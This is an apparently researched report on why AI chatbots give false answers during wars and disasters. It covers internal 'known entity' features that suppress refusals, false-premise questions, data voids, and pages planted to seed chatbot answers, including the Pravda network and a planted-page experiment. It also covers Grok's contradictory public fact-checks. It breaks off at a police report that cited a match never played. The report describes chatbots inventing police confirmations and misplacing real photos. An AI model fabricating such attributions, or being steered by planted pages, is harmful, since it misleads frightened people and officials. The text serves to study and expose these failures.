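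The evidence that benchmarks cause the guessing is indirect. Kalai and colleagues surveyed how tests award points, but did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them. OpenAI writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and blames the incentives they create for developers. Its newer model abstains on half of one test's questions even though the old benchmarks are still in place, so developers can evidently resist the incentive.

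### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Post-training teaches models to decline some questions, and whether a model declines seems to depend heavily on whether the name in the question is familiar. The most detailed early evidence comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two small models in Google's Gemma 2 family. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the Gemma models for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

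They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. One feature became active almost exclusively on known names and another on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film title "20 Angry Men" activated the second. The same two features worked for all four types of name. As expected, 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff more often activated the "unknown" feature.

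To test whether the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues turned them up and down while the chat version of the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown names. With the "unknown" feature turned up, the model declined nearly every question. When they removed its ability to represent that feature, it declined far fewer than usual. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, that the unmodified model had declined. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

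Part of the mechanism is in attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads retrieve facts about a name, and they attended less to the name when the "unknown" feature was strong.

In 2025 Anthropic traced the internal circuits of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a similar mechanism. According to the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, which discusses that work, Claude refuses by default, and "known entity" features suppress that refusal. Sify's *AI hallucinations are a lie* describes an experiment in which the researchers suppressed the refusal pathway and stimulated the "known entity" features for Michael Batkin, a made-up person, and the model confidently made up an answer.

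This may explain errors about organizations, because the switch responds to the name and not to the particular fact the user asks about. A chatbot is likely to decline a question about a clinic that appears nowhere in its training text, and to answer correctly when the text covers the matter thoroughly. Errors are more likely for organizations in between, whose names appear often enough to switch off "I don't know" although the text lacks the detail the user wants. City of York Council is probably an example, since plenty of text mentions it but very little records what it has or hasn't announced about flags.

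In a war or a disaster, almost every organization falls somewhere between known and unknown to a language model. The model may have been trained on a great deal of text about the Red Cross or a national airline, but on nothing about what it did this morning. The new song titles in Ferrando's test could set off the "unknown" feature because the titles themselves were new. A familiar organization's name doesn't set it off, even when the events are new.

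This remains an inference with two gaps. Ferrando and colleagues excluded half-known names, which are the ones at issue, and they tested no organizations, unless cities count. The forum post offers some support. It extended the steering experiments to Arabic, where the Gemma model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked despite the error. Recognizing a name and having the right fact about it are evidently separate inside the model.

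Later studies give mixed evidence on whether a confabulation has a signature of its own. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched 32,768 features in a small model and found one that has a causal effect on refusing. It promotes the word "as" and its Chinese equivalent, with which the model's refusals tend to open. The search found no comparable feature for wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned the topic, phrasing or format of an attempted answer. This agrees with Anthropic's account, in which a confabulation happens because the refusal fails to occur. *HalluSAE* (2026), however, found individual features that correspond to particular kinds of error, including confusion between entities and shifted numbers. The findings are compatible if there are several kinds of error and no feature that marks falsehood in general,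 but the two studies used different methods, so it is too early to be sure.

Ferrando and colleagues did find a partial warning sign. In the chat version of an earlier small Gemma model, one feature was stronger before a wrong answer than before a right one in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases such as a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation." So this model represents the idea that nobody knows yet, but it often answers anyway. Asking it directly doesn't help much. When the researchers asked a Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned toward "yes."

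### Tests on little-known names

The benchmark WildHallucinations (2024) took its names from real conversations with chatbots, and models made more errors about those without a Wikipedia page. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested which names a panel of models recognized. Many models said they did not know the most obscure names, and almost none said this about universally known ones. But one group of models wrote a confident biography every time, including for people they had evidently confused with somebody else. The test therefore counts a name as recognized only if the answer contains something true of the right person, since counting every fluent answer would inflate the scores of models that make things up.

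Some models decline to answer when asked about an obscure name, which shows that a language model can handle such questions safely. Because other models never decline, general statements about what "AI" does when someone asks about a village clinic need care.

A name can also give a model material for a guess. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of spurious correlations, which are common in the data but do not hold in every case, and tested models on known and unknown people. As the correlations grew stronger, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and invented more answers. They hardly invented anything about known people, but they declined too often. Organization names carry many such associations. A hospital with a saint's name suggests a religious founder, and a club with a town's name suggests a ground in that town. If the result carries over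 to organizations, these associations would make a model more likely to invent other details, and its guesses would look reasonable to a local reader.

Long answers give a language model more chances to invent details. If a summary contains five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that it contains no error is only about a third. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) examined the names and other specifics, both true and false, in long answers by Llama 3.1 8B and found that dates, people and organizations were the most common types. Some errors were in the relation between items rather than in a single name. These resemble an answer that puts a real airline at a real airport on the wrong day.

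### Questions that assume something false

Users often put the falsehood into the question, as in "Why did the council call the flags racist?" when the council never did. When people ask why something happened, it usually did happen, so in most text the reply accepts the premise. A model that continues text in a likely way will tend to do the same.

The closest test of this is *CANDY*, a study of fact-checking in Chinese by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). They had sixteen language models and three reasoning models judge about 20,000 true and false claims that had circulated between 2017 and 2024. One experiment used 200 claims that had led GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, to invent supporting facts. When the researchers reversed each claim, changing "this happened" to "this did not happen", 93% of the answers still contained fabrication, and 57% of the explanations switched to agree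 with the new version. When they rephrased the claims as questions, the share of answers containing fabrication fell to 14%, and most answers reasoned about the matter or admitted a gap in knowledge.

Some of that fall is probably an artifact. Guo and colleagues chose claims that GPT-4o had already failed on, so some second attempts would have gone better by luck alone. The reversed claims are a rough check on this, and they produced almost no improvement, which suggests that most of the effect comes from the wording. The experiment compared plain assertions with open questions. It did not directly test loaded questions, such as the one about the flags, but their effect is probably closer to that of assertions. A frightened user would be sensible to ask whether the hospital has closed rather than why, though few people are that careful with their wording during an air raid.

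### Imitation of news style

One false claim in the *CANDY* collection was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. Police found that no such case had occurred. One model answered that the story was true, cited a "police report," and added that the local government had confirmed the number of victims. The claim came from the prompt, but the model invented the police report and the confirmation and attributed them to real institutions.

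Guo and colleagues found that in about 30% of replies on breaking social news, models used stock phrases saying that official institutions had emphasized the incident and that media such as CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, or the BBC had covered it widely. The figure seems to come from a manual check of explanations that were already flawed. If so, the share among all replies would be lower. It is still the most direct evidence that models attribute confirmation to organizations as a matter of style. News reports on violent crimes nearly always cite the police, so text that imitates a news report will cite them too, whether or not the police have made a statement.

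Guo and colleagues suspect that post-training makes this worse, though they did not test it. Much of post-training relies on people's ratings of answers, and they think it rewards coherent, natural-sounding text without penalizing factual errors enough. This would fit the argument about benchmarks, since raters who can't check a claim on the spot may well prefer an answer that cites an official source.

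The broader results show why the problem is worse for news than for general knowledge. On average, models correctly judged about 70% of claims from after their training cutoffs, compared with 77% of earlier claims. With the most helpful instructions, they correctly judged 83% of claims about culture but only 69% of those about disasters. Of 22,000 explanations that the team read, 4,891 were flawed, and the largest category was outright fabrication, with 1,703 cases. Longer deliberation did not eliminate fabrication, which accounted for more than 40% of the flawed explanations that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-QwQ-Plus gave for claims after the cutoff.

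All of these models have training cutoffs in 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. However, how often a model mentions its cutoff does not depend much on its general ability. On average the models did so less than 30% of the time, while the Chinese model Yi-large did so more than 95% of the time. When a chatbot mentions its cutoff, someone asking about this morning's air raid has a reason to look elsewhere.

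## Why web search does not prevent errors in the first hours

Web search is the usual remedy for a training cutoff, and it probably often works for events a few days old. It helps much less in the first hours after an attack or accident, because the chatbot can only find what somebody has already published. It can also still make mistakes while writing an answer from correct pages.

### From the question to the answer

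A chatbot with web access does not always use it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that may search the web when a user asks something, sometimes in several rounds. If the system skips the search, the user gets an answer from training data that predate the event. If it does search, it builds the query largely from the user's words, including any mistaken assumption. Suppose people in the besieged town have heard, wrongly, that the hospital moved its patients to the girls' school. If someone asks why the hospital chose the girls' school, the chatbot will probably search for pages about that school, and the best matches may be pages that repeat the rumor.

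A search engine ranks pages by how well they match the query, and usually also by how recent and well established they are. It returns a top result even when none of the pages is any good. An hour after a shell hits a hospital, the best match may be an article about an evacuation there two years ago, or at another hospital with a similar name. A model that overlooks the date will report the old evacuation as news.

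Accurate pages may also be missing from the index. Google took up to two days to index the test pages that Guerra and colleagues put on a long-established site, and crawlers for AI services took ten days to reach them. Search engines surely visit big news sites much sooner. But a notice on a clinic's own small website may take as long to be indexed as the test pages did, and the emergency may be over by then.

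ChatGPT retrieved nearly 9,600 pages for 172 deliberately obscure questions and cited 229 of those pages. It was slightly less likely to retrieve pages that clearly named the person or organization behind them, and no more likely to cite them than other pages. This is a poor way to choose among early reports, because knowing the source is often the best way to judge whether a report is true. Many early reports are honest mistakes, like the false reports of hotel explosions during the Mumbai attack. A chatbot searching that evening might have found several pages that all went back to one mistaken caller and taken their agreement for confirmation.

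Finally, when the model writes its answer from the selected pages, it can apply a true report to the wrong subject, for instance by giving one hospital's casualty figures for another. This can still happen with better pages, as Google found after a plane crash in India.

### The Air India crash

On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787-8 Dreamliner bound for London crashed shortly after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board. That day a Reddit user typed "last airbus fatal crash" into Google. The results page included an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from search results. NDTV's *How Is Airbus Not Suing Google?* (2025) reproduces its text, which described the Air India crash as the most recent fatal Airbus crash and identified the plane as an Airbus A330-243.

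Most of the summary was correct, including the date, airline, city, destination and number of people on board. But it got the manufacturer wrong, so Google in effect blamed Airbus for the crash of a plane made by its main competitor, Boeing. The user posted a screenshot and asked how anyone could allow this.

The AI summaries probably muddled references to Airbus as Boeing's competitor, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google AI Overview Reportedly Misstates Aircraft Manufacturer as Airbus Instead of Boeing*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures. News reports that mentioned both companies would have matched a search containing the word "airbus," and they were also the most recent reports of any crash. The wording of the search also implied that the answer would be an Airbus. To answer correctly, the model had to skip the crash that dominated the results and go back to an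 older one.

This explains the word "Airbus" but not "A330-243." A retrieved page may have mentioned that type, or the model may have filled in a plausible one after writing "Airbus." Google's public statement did not give a cause.

The error was also intermittent. When reporters at Ars Technica, a technology news site, ran similar searches, some of Google's summaries named Boeing, some named Airbus and some blamed both. Some of these were right, so missing information was evidently not the cause.

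Google removed the faulty summary by hand. It told Ars Technica that it uses such examples to update its systems, and that AI Overviews are about as accurate as Featured Snippets, an older feature that shows a passage from a web page with the search results. But removing one summary doesn't prevent the same error when someone words the search slightly differently. The accuracy comparison seems to cover searches of every kind, few of which concern a plane that crashed the same day, so it isn't very reassuring about the first hours of a crisis.

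### Data voids

For many questions in a crisis, hardly any web pages exist. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described this condition, the data void, in a 2019 report about ordinary search engines for the research institute Data & Society. When few or no reliable pages cover a topic, whatever else exists fills the results, including pages published for that purpose.

Guerra and colleagues summarize the five situations in which Golebiewski and boyd found data voids: breaking news, newly coined terms, old terms that reputable writers have stopped using, rival phrasings that lead to separate sets of pages, and loaded questions that reputable sources don't address. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people published false claims blaming left-wing groups before officials had released any information, and searches for the town's name turned up those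 claims. Search engines made this worse by favoring recent pages, although people searching for news usually want recent pages.

An information gap and a data void often occur together in the first hours, but the void can last longer if journalists never look into the question people are asking or if nobody covers the event in the user's language.

Ordinary search results give readers some warning of a void when they show a mixture of blogs and fringe forums but no familiar news outlet. Guerra and colleagues point out that a chatbot hides these signs by turning the same pages into a few confidently worded paragraphs.

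To measure the effect, they made up 56 harmless stories, including one about small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow always being red. After checking that the web held little or nothing about each story, they published a single page on it. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every story in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, which gave 504 answers. They recorded whether each answer repeated the page's content or linked to it.

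The invented pages got into 31% of the answers. No answer drew on the sites that search engines had barely indexed. Excluding those sites, the share was 42%. In 144 of the 156 affected answers, the model repeated the content and linked to the page, so a careful user could at least have checked where it came from.

Breaking-news stories got into answers most often, with odds about 3.6 times the average for the five kinds of void. Conspiracy questions had the lowest odds, perhaps because they triggered the models' safeguards. The breaking-news estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 8.2, because it rests on ten or eleven stories. The events were mostly ones such as exhibitions and conferences, and the questions came weeks later, so the experiment did not reproduce the first hour of an attack. In a real emergency, search engines would also need time to index false pages,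 though they constantly visit busy platforms where people can post them. The team attached one story to heavily covered news instead, and it appeared in one of nine answers. Heavy coverage may protect users, but a single story is weak evidence for that.

Users could do little to protect themselves. Switching models or asking skeptically made no large difference, although skeptical questions produced more warnings. Of the 149 answers that repeated an invented page's content, only 27% included a caveat such as "unverified." With skeptical questions, the share was 54% for ChatGPT but 29% for Gemini. All three models brought up a story slightly more often, by three to six stories out of 56, when the question used more of the story's own words. People who are careful enough to check a rumor will naturally repeat the names and details they have heard, which makes them slightly more likely to be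 shown the story.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Guerra and colleagues planted one page per story, whereas the Pravda network publishes millions of pages. The network is a group of websites that republish material from sanctioned Russian news outlets and Telegram channels. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the French counter-disinformation agency VIGINUM exposed the network in 2024 and attributed it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The European Union sanctioned Tigerweb in 2025.

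The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the Pravda network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably writing for AI systems, and called the tactic LLM grooming. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported that ChatGPT and Gemini had used Pravda material without disclosing the network's links to Russia.

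In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported how ten leading chatbots responded to 15 false claims spread by the Moscow-based Pravda network (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The testers put each claim to every chatbot in three ways: as an innocent question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. The full text, including the method, is available as the AI Incident Database's *'Pravda' Network, Successor to 'Portal Kombat,' Allegedly Seeding AI Models* (2025).

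A few weeks later, a team led from Manchester and Bern ran a similar test and found much less. Their paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots and repeated each one four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
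|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles, one of them malicious | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions, 5 of them adapted from NewsGuard |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

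The two studies differ almost sevenfold on how often chatbots repeated the claims, but much less on how often they linked to the Pravda network. Even excluding the two chatbots that never cite sources, about 16% of the answers in NewsGuard's test linked to the network, roughly twice the share in the other study. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how the testers asked their questions and scored the answers, rather than from how often the chatbots found Pravda pages.

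The wording of the question could matter a great deal. Sadeghi and Blachez report that when they asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. President Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked only whether Zelensky had banned it.

Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts meant to get around safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair. NewsGuard put debunks in a separate category, but it did count an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim and merely urged caution. Estimating how often users would be misled requires counting those answers separately, and NewsGuard didn't publish enough to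 allow that. On the other hand, NewsGuard tested more chatbots, and frightened people do ask loaded questions.

The studies also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 answers with links to Pravda sites, all in response to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The three broad questions, including whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. Major news outlets had covered and debunked the broad claims, so the chatbots had better pages to draw on. If the network had succeeded in flooding the models, its links should have appeared in answers to broad questions too. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the links better than grooming does.

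This is good evidence that coverage protects users, but it does not rule out the Pravda network as a cause of errors, because planted pages can fill data voids. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, treats grooming as an attempt to exploit these voids, so the two are parts of the same explanation. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and that a campaign aimed at voids would be more selective. That is a reasonable point about intent, but a publisher that copies everything will still end up as the only source on many obscure questions.

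The void explanation also fits the links better than it fits the false answers. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim but never linked to a Pravda site. It may have used Pravda pages without citing them, but confabulation could also explain those answers. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that confabulation was the cause, because they saw no invented web addresses and because several chatbots got the same questions wrong. The second reason is weak, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so chatbots that guess independently can give the same one without sharing a source.

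Neither test can show whether the network has affected the models' training, because the chatbots could search the web. According to Odessa Journal, OpenAI told the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that part of the problem came from search results and not from manipulation of the model. If so, the cause can change from day to day as pages appear and disappear.

Alyukov and colleagues think users will rarely see such content in normal conditions, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. In a war or disaster, specific questions about poorly covered topics are common. Residents want to know which school took in the patients and whether a certain bridge is still standing, and reliable outlets may publish nothing about either for some hours.

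### Newer tests on false stories

In March 2026, fake videos circulated in which the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth appeared to criticize Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Fact-checkers at the Armenian news outlet CivilNet debunked them. Months later, the same team asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude whether internationally renowned artists had criticized Pashinyan. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that the chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers.

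Claude, answering in Russian, gave the singer Serj Tankian as the most telling example. In several answers, Gemini added the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. CivilNet could not find any such criticism from the three. The question is broad, and some of the answers would be right if the fact-checkers missed a statement. But none of the three appeared in the fake videos, so the models seem to have added new names to an old falsehood.

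The question was part of a larger test of chatbots on seven false or misleading stories that circulated around Armenia's June 2026 election. CivilNet asked about each story in Armenian, Russian and English, twice per chatbot, using neutral questions, leading questions and instructions to play a role such as a pro-Russian analyst. It collected 504 answers from the chatbots' free versions. The models produced propaganda in 53% of the role-playing answers, compared with 7% of answers to neutral questions and 4% of answers to leading ones.

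Twelve answers to neutral questions were wrong. Eleven of them concerned the artists, while the other six stories together had one wrong answer in roughly 144 attempts. The average error rate can therefore be low even when models are wrong almost half the time on one subject, and users cannot tell which subject that is. Hovhannisyan and colleagues suggest that the models did slightly better on leading questions because an openly false premise is easier to recognize. NewsGuard's example about Truth Social is a counterexample, though newer models may have become better at spotting such premises. The published account does not show which answers relied on web search, so old training data could also be responsible for the errors.

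The language of a question can also affect a chatbot's accuracy. In October 2023 and again in May 2024, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (*LLMs as information warriors?*, 2024) asked three chatbots about Russia's war in Ukraine. All three became more accurate in English, but Google's became less accurate in languages with less training text. A later study by the Policy Genome project, reported by Euronews (2026), also found that the language of a question affects how likely the answer is to contain disinformation. Either thinner coverage or weaker training in some languages would produce this pattern.

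Chatbots can also mistake a fake organization for a real one. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it. Researchers at the British think tank Demos asked five companies' models, in English, French and German, about 50 claims from its articles. All five models cited the foundation favorably at least some of the time (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Euronews). Asked whether Ukraine was processing human meat for its troops, a small OpenAI model cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence.

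In *AI Manipulation*, Carl Miller, who co-wrote the report, gives the total as 3,000 answers. In 16.6% of them, the model endorsed the foundation's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots play along with leading questions about made-up stories roughly one time in six, but objects that this doesn't show that Russia rigged the websites to fool AI models. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a retired model that was available only to developers. The result may therefore be a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users saw.

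Users sometimes ask for a sanctioned source. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes tests that Reporters Without Borders ran in June and August 2026. Those three chatbots summarized articles from the sanctioned outlets RT and Sputnik on request, without consistently mentioning the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. Meta's refusal shows that a company can keep known outlets out of its chatbot's answers, but a list of known outlets is less useful against a site that appeared an hour ago. NewsGuard reports that the Pravda network keeps adding new domains.

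## How a wrong answer gets out: public replies and official reports

A chatbot's false answer does more damage when it reaches people other than the one who asked, and the best-documented cases spread by two routes. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, replies in public when a user tags it, so everyone reading the thread can see its errors at once. An answer given in a private chat spreads only when someone copies it into a message, a briefing or an official document. The copy often doesn't mention that a chatbot wrote the text, an omission called source loss.

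Public replies and official reports differ in who can catch an error. Anyone in a public thread can see that the reply came from Grok and object, but only after other people have read it. A colleague could catch an error in an official report before it goes out, but would need some reason to doubt a page that looks like every other page.

### Grok and the fake airport

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag xAI's chatbot Grok for free, and many used it to check what they were seeing when Israel attacked Iran that June. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a study by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, covers the first days of the conflict. The researchers collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between June 12 and 15, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to identify nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation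 and verification, for example by judging whether a video was old or AI-generated.

The 130,000 figure shows how heavily people relied on Grok but doesn't measure how often it was wrong. It may be somewhat high, since the classifier counted indirect references such as mentions of regional tension. To assess accuracy, the researchers looked closely at a few viral posts. The most revealing was a video of a wrecked airport.

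An AI-generated video presented as Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion Airport after an Iranian strike was viewed more than 6.8 million times. The uploader insisted that it was real, dared other users to check with Grok, and tagged Grok too. Grok called the footage "likely fabricated," but users kept tagging Grok under the video, 353 times in all, and it replied 312 times.

The replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some said nothing had happened to the airport, while others confirmed the damage and attributed it to a real Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion the month before, on May 4. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. In some replies, Grok cited text that it said appeared in the video, such as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport," but the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv," in Arabic.

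Before a Community Note (a correction that users write and rate) appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's replies affirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The share was 34% including replies that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. DFRLab does not say how many replies came before the note, but there were at most 245, because 67 of the 312 replies cited it. So at most about 76 of them affirmed the Tel Aviv story. That is few compared with 6.8 million views, and many viewers presumably never opened the replies.

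The inconsistency was a problem for those who did open the replies. If each reply has a 31% chance of affirming the strike, and the replies are independent, someone who reads five has about an 84% chance of seeing at least one that does. Most such readers would also see a denial, which might make them suspicious. But anyone who wants the story to be true can take a screenshot of a reply that affirms it and leave out the others.

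No person reviews Grok's replies before they appear in a thread. The correction that finally worked was a note that other users attached to the post. The earliest screenshot showing the note is from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing it at 2:40 p.m. Its answers then improved, although a few still treated the footage as real while the note was visible. The speed of the change suggests that Grok's answers draw on what is attached to a post. If so, false replies in the same thread might also affect them, though DFRLab did not test this.

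### Genuine news as support for fake footage

A second AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok answered several times that the footage appeared to be real, citing CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. It had found reliable pages, which correctly reported that Iran was striking Israel, but they didn't support its conclusion about the video. A reader who saw the three names could easily think that three newsrooms had confirmed the footage.

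Users also asked Grok whether certain accounts spoke for the Iranian state. Grok called Daily Iran Military, which posted viral content under the handle @IRIran_Military, "the official account of Iran's military" in one reply and "not the official Iranian military account" in another. It also tied a second account, which posted in Arabic, to Iran's government in one answer and denied the link in the next. X labeled Daily Iran Military a commentary account, but both accounts had the blue checkmark, which used to mean that the platform had verified the owner and now comes with a paid subscription.

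This error is probably more serious than the one about the airport, because it affects how users read everything the account posts afterward. A user who believes that an account belongs to Iran's armed forces will read its next claim about a sunken ship or a downed aircraft as an official statement. DFRLab doesn't say how its researchers determined whether the account was official, and most people can't ask the Iranian military during a war.

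Grok did answer consistently about one story. A post of June 13 claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The same user had posted the claim before as an April Fools' joke, but this time more than four million people saw it. DFRLab read over 170 of Grok's replies about it, and in all of them Grok said it could not verify the claim. One likely reason Grok was more consistent here than on the airport is that it could search for text about the general's whereabouts and find none, whereas the airport required it to interpret a picture. This is only one case, but it shows that a reply bot can repeat the same cautious answer even when many people ask.

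### Real events that Grok placed elsewhere

The airport replies made a fake look genuine. A chatbot can do as much harm by making the opposite error and assigning real evidence to the wrong time and place, because this gives people a reason to dismiss something that happened.

In August 2025 the French news agency AFP distributed a picture that its photographer Omar al-Qattaa had taken in Gaza City of Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms. When X users asked Grok where the picture came from, it answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni girl, in October 2018. The answer was easy to believe because Amal Hussain was a real child whose photograph was published around the world during the famine in Yemen. Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the Gaza picture, then faced accusations of spreading disinformation. AFP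 reported that Grok admitted its mistake when users challenged it, but repeated the claim about Yemen the following day.

Correcting a chatbot in one conversation does not change the underlying model, so it is not surprising that Grok repeated the error. AFP settled the case with its own record of who took the picture, where and when. News agencies keep such records for every photograph they sell, and few other organizations could have answered so quickly. Users could have checked just as easily without Grok by finding the original, which AFP had published with its date and place.

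The same thing happened on a larger scale after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a naval site with links to the Revolutionary Guard. People shared footage and asked Grok to identify it. According to *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, a review by the Persian-language fact-checking group Factnameh, Grok replied that the videos showed the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. It said that pictures of freshly dug graves for the Minab victims were from Jakarta, Indonesia, and at other times explained the same pictures differently.

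These answers look very much like a model matching a scene to the most similar well-known one. Peshawar is among the most heavily reported school attacks of recent decades, while Minab was too recent to be in the training data. The graves are harder to explain this way. In either case, a reader inclined to doubt the strike now had a named place and a year to cite.

Factnameh's other examples run in both directions:

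| What people asked about | Grok's answer | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles falling on Tel Aviv like rain, with no sound at impact | Real footage | AI-generated video |
| A slogan on a missile, "In memory of Epstein Island victims" | "Death to Israel" | Text that someone had added to an AI-generated image |
| Buildings destroyed, supposedly in Israel | Recent footage from Tehran | An earlier Israeli strike in Gaza |
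| A crowd pledging allegiance to a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei, the Supreme Leader's son | Sometimes real, sometimes fabricated | AI-generated video |

Factnameh also compared Grok's answers in English and Arabic about the same video of falling missiles. In English, Grok described real Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it answered that the footage had nothing to do with Iran and connected it with Gaza. Both answers were wrong. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise at the Poynter Institute, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what a picture shows partly from the words of the question, which would explain why the location it gives can change with the language.

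Mahadevan recommends asking narrow questions, such as what text is visible or which details are too blurred to identify, instead of "Is this real?" This is good advice for a journalist with time to spare, but people in a war want to know whether what they are seeing is real. The advice would also have failed in at least two of the cases above, because Grok misread the words on the missile and, in 2025, the word on the airport.

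Factnameh's review cannot show how often Grok was wrong about the war, because Factnameh picked out failures and doesn't say how many answers it examined. Factnameh also reports that people often took the wrong answers as confirmation and passed them on, which is plausible, but it gives no figures. Measuring Grok's accuracy across topics takes a different kind of study.

### How an answer loses its source

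A wrong Grok reply still has Grok's name on it, and screenshots usually keep the name. Readers can therefore discount the claim according to how much they distrust chatbots, and other users know which chatbot to complain about.

Text copied from a private chat has no such label. This tends to happen through ordinary office work. Someone asks a question, copies the sentence they need from the answer, and leaves behind the question, any links and the warning that AI can make mistakes. They then fit the sentence into a document written in the house style. The document goes out under a department's name, so the next reader takes the claim to be the department's.

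Details drop out when people pass a story on, as they did in Allport and Postman's experiments, and the source is easily lost because the story makes sense without it. A written document keeps the false detail and omits only its source, which would have made a reader doubt it.

Suppose an official thinks that 70% of a chatbot's specific claims are right, and 95% of those from the police. If a police document includes a chatbot claim without labeling it, the official will think it has a 5% chance of being wrong, when the right figure is 30%. The official's reasoning is sound, given what the document shows. The problem gets worse if a second document repeats the claim from the first, which intelligence officers call circular reporting.

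### The match that Maccabi Tel Aviv never played

On November 6, 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting supporters in the stadium. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which includes the city council, the police and other services, had decided in October to bar them. The decision caused a national argument, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer called it wrong. The group had relied on West Midlands Police, who classed the match as high risk and submitted a report on how Maccabi's supporters had behaved at earlier matches.

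One of the matches in the report, between Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham United, had never taken place.

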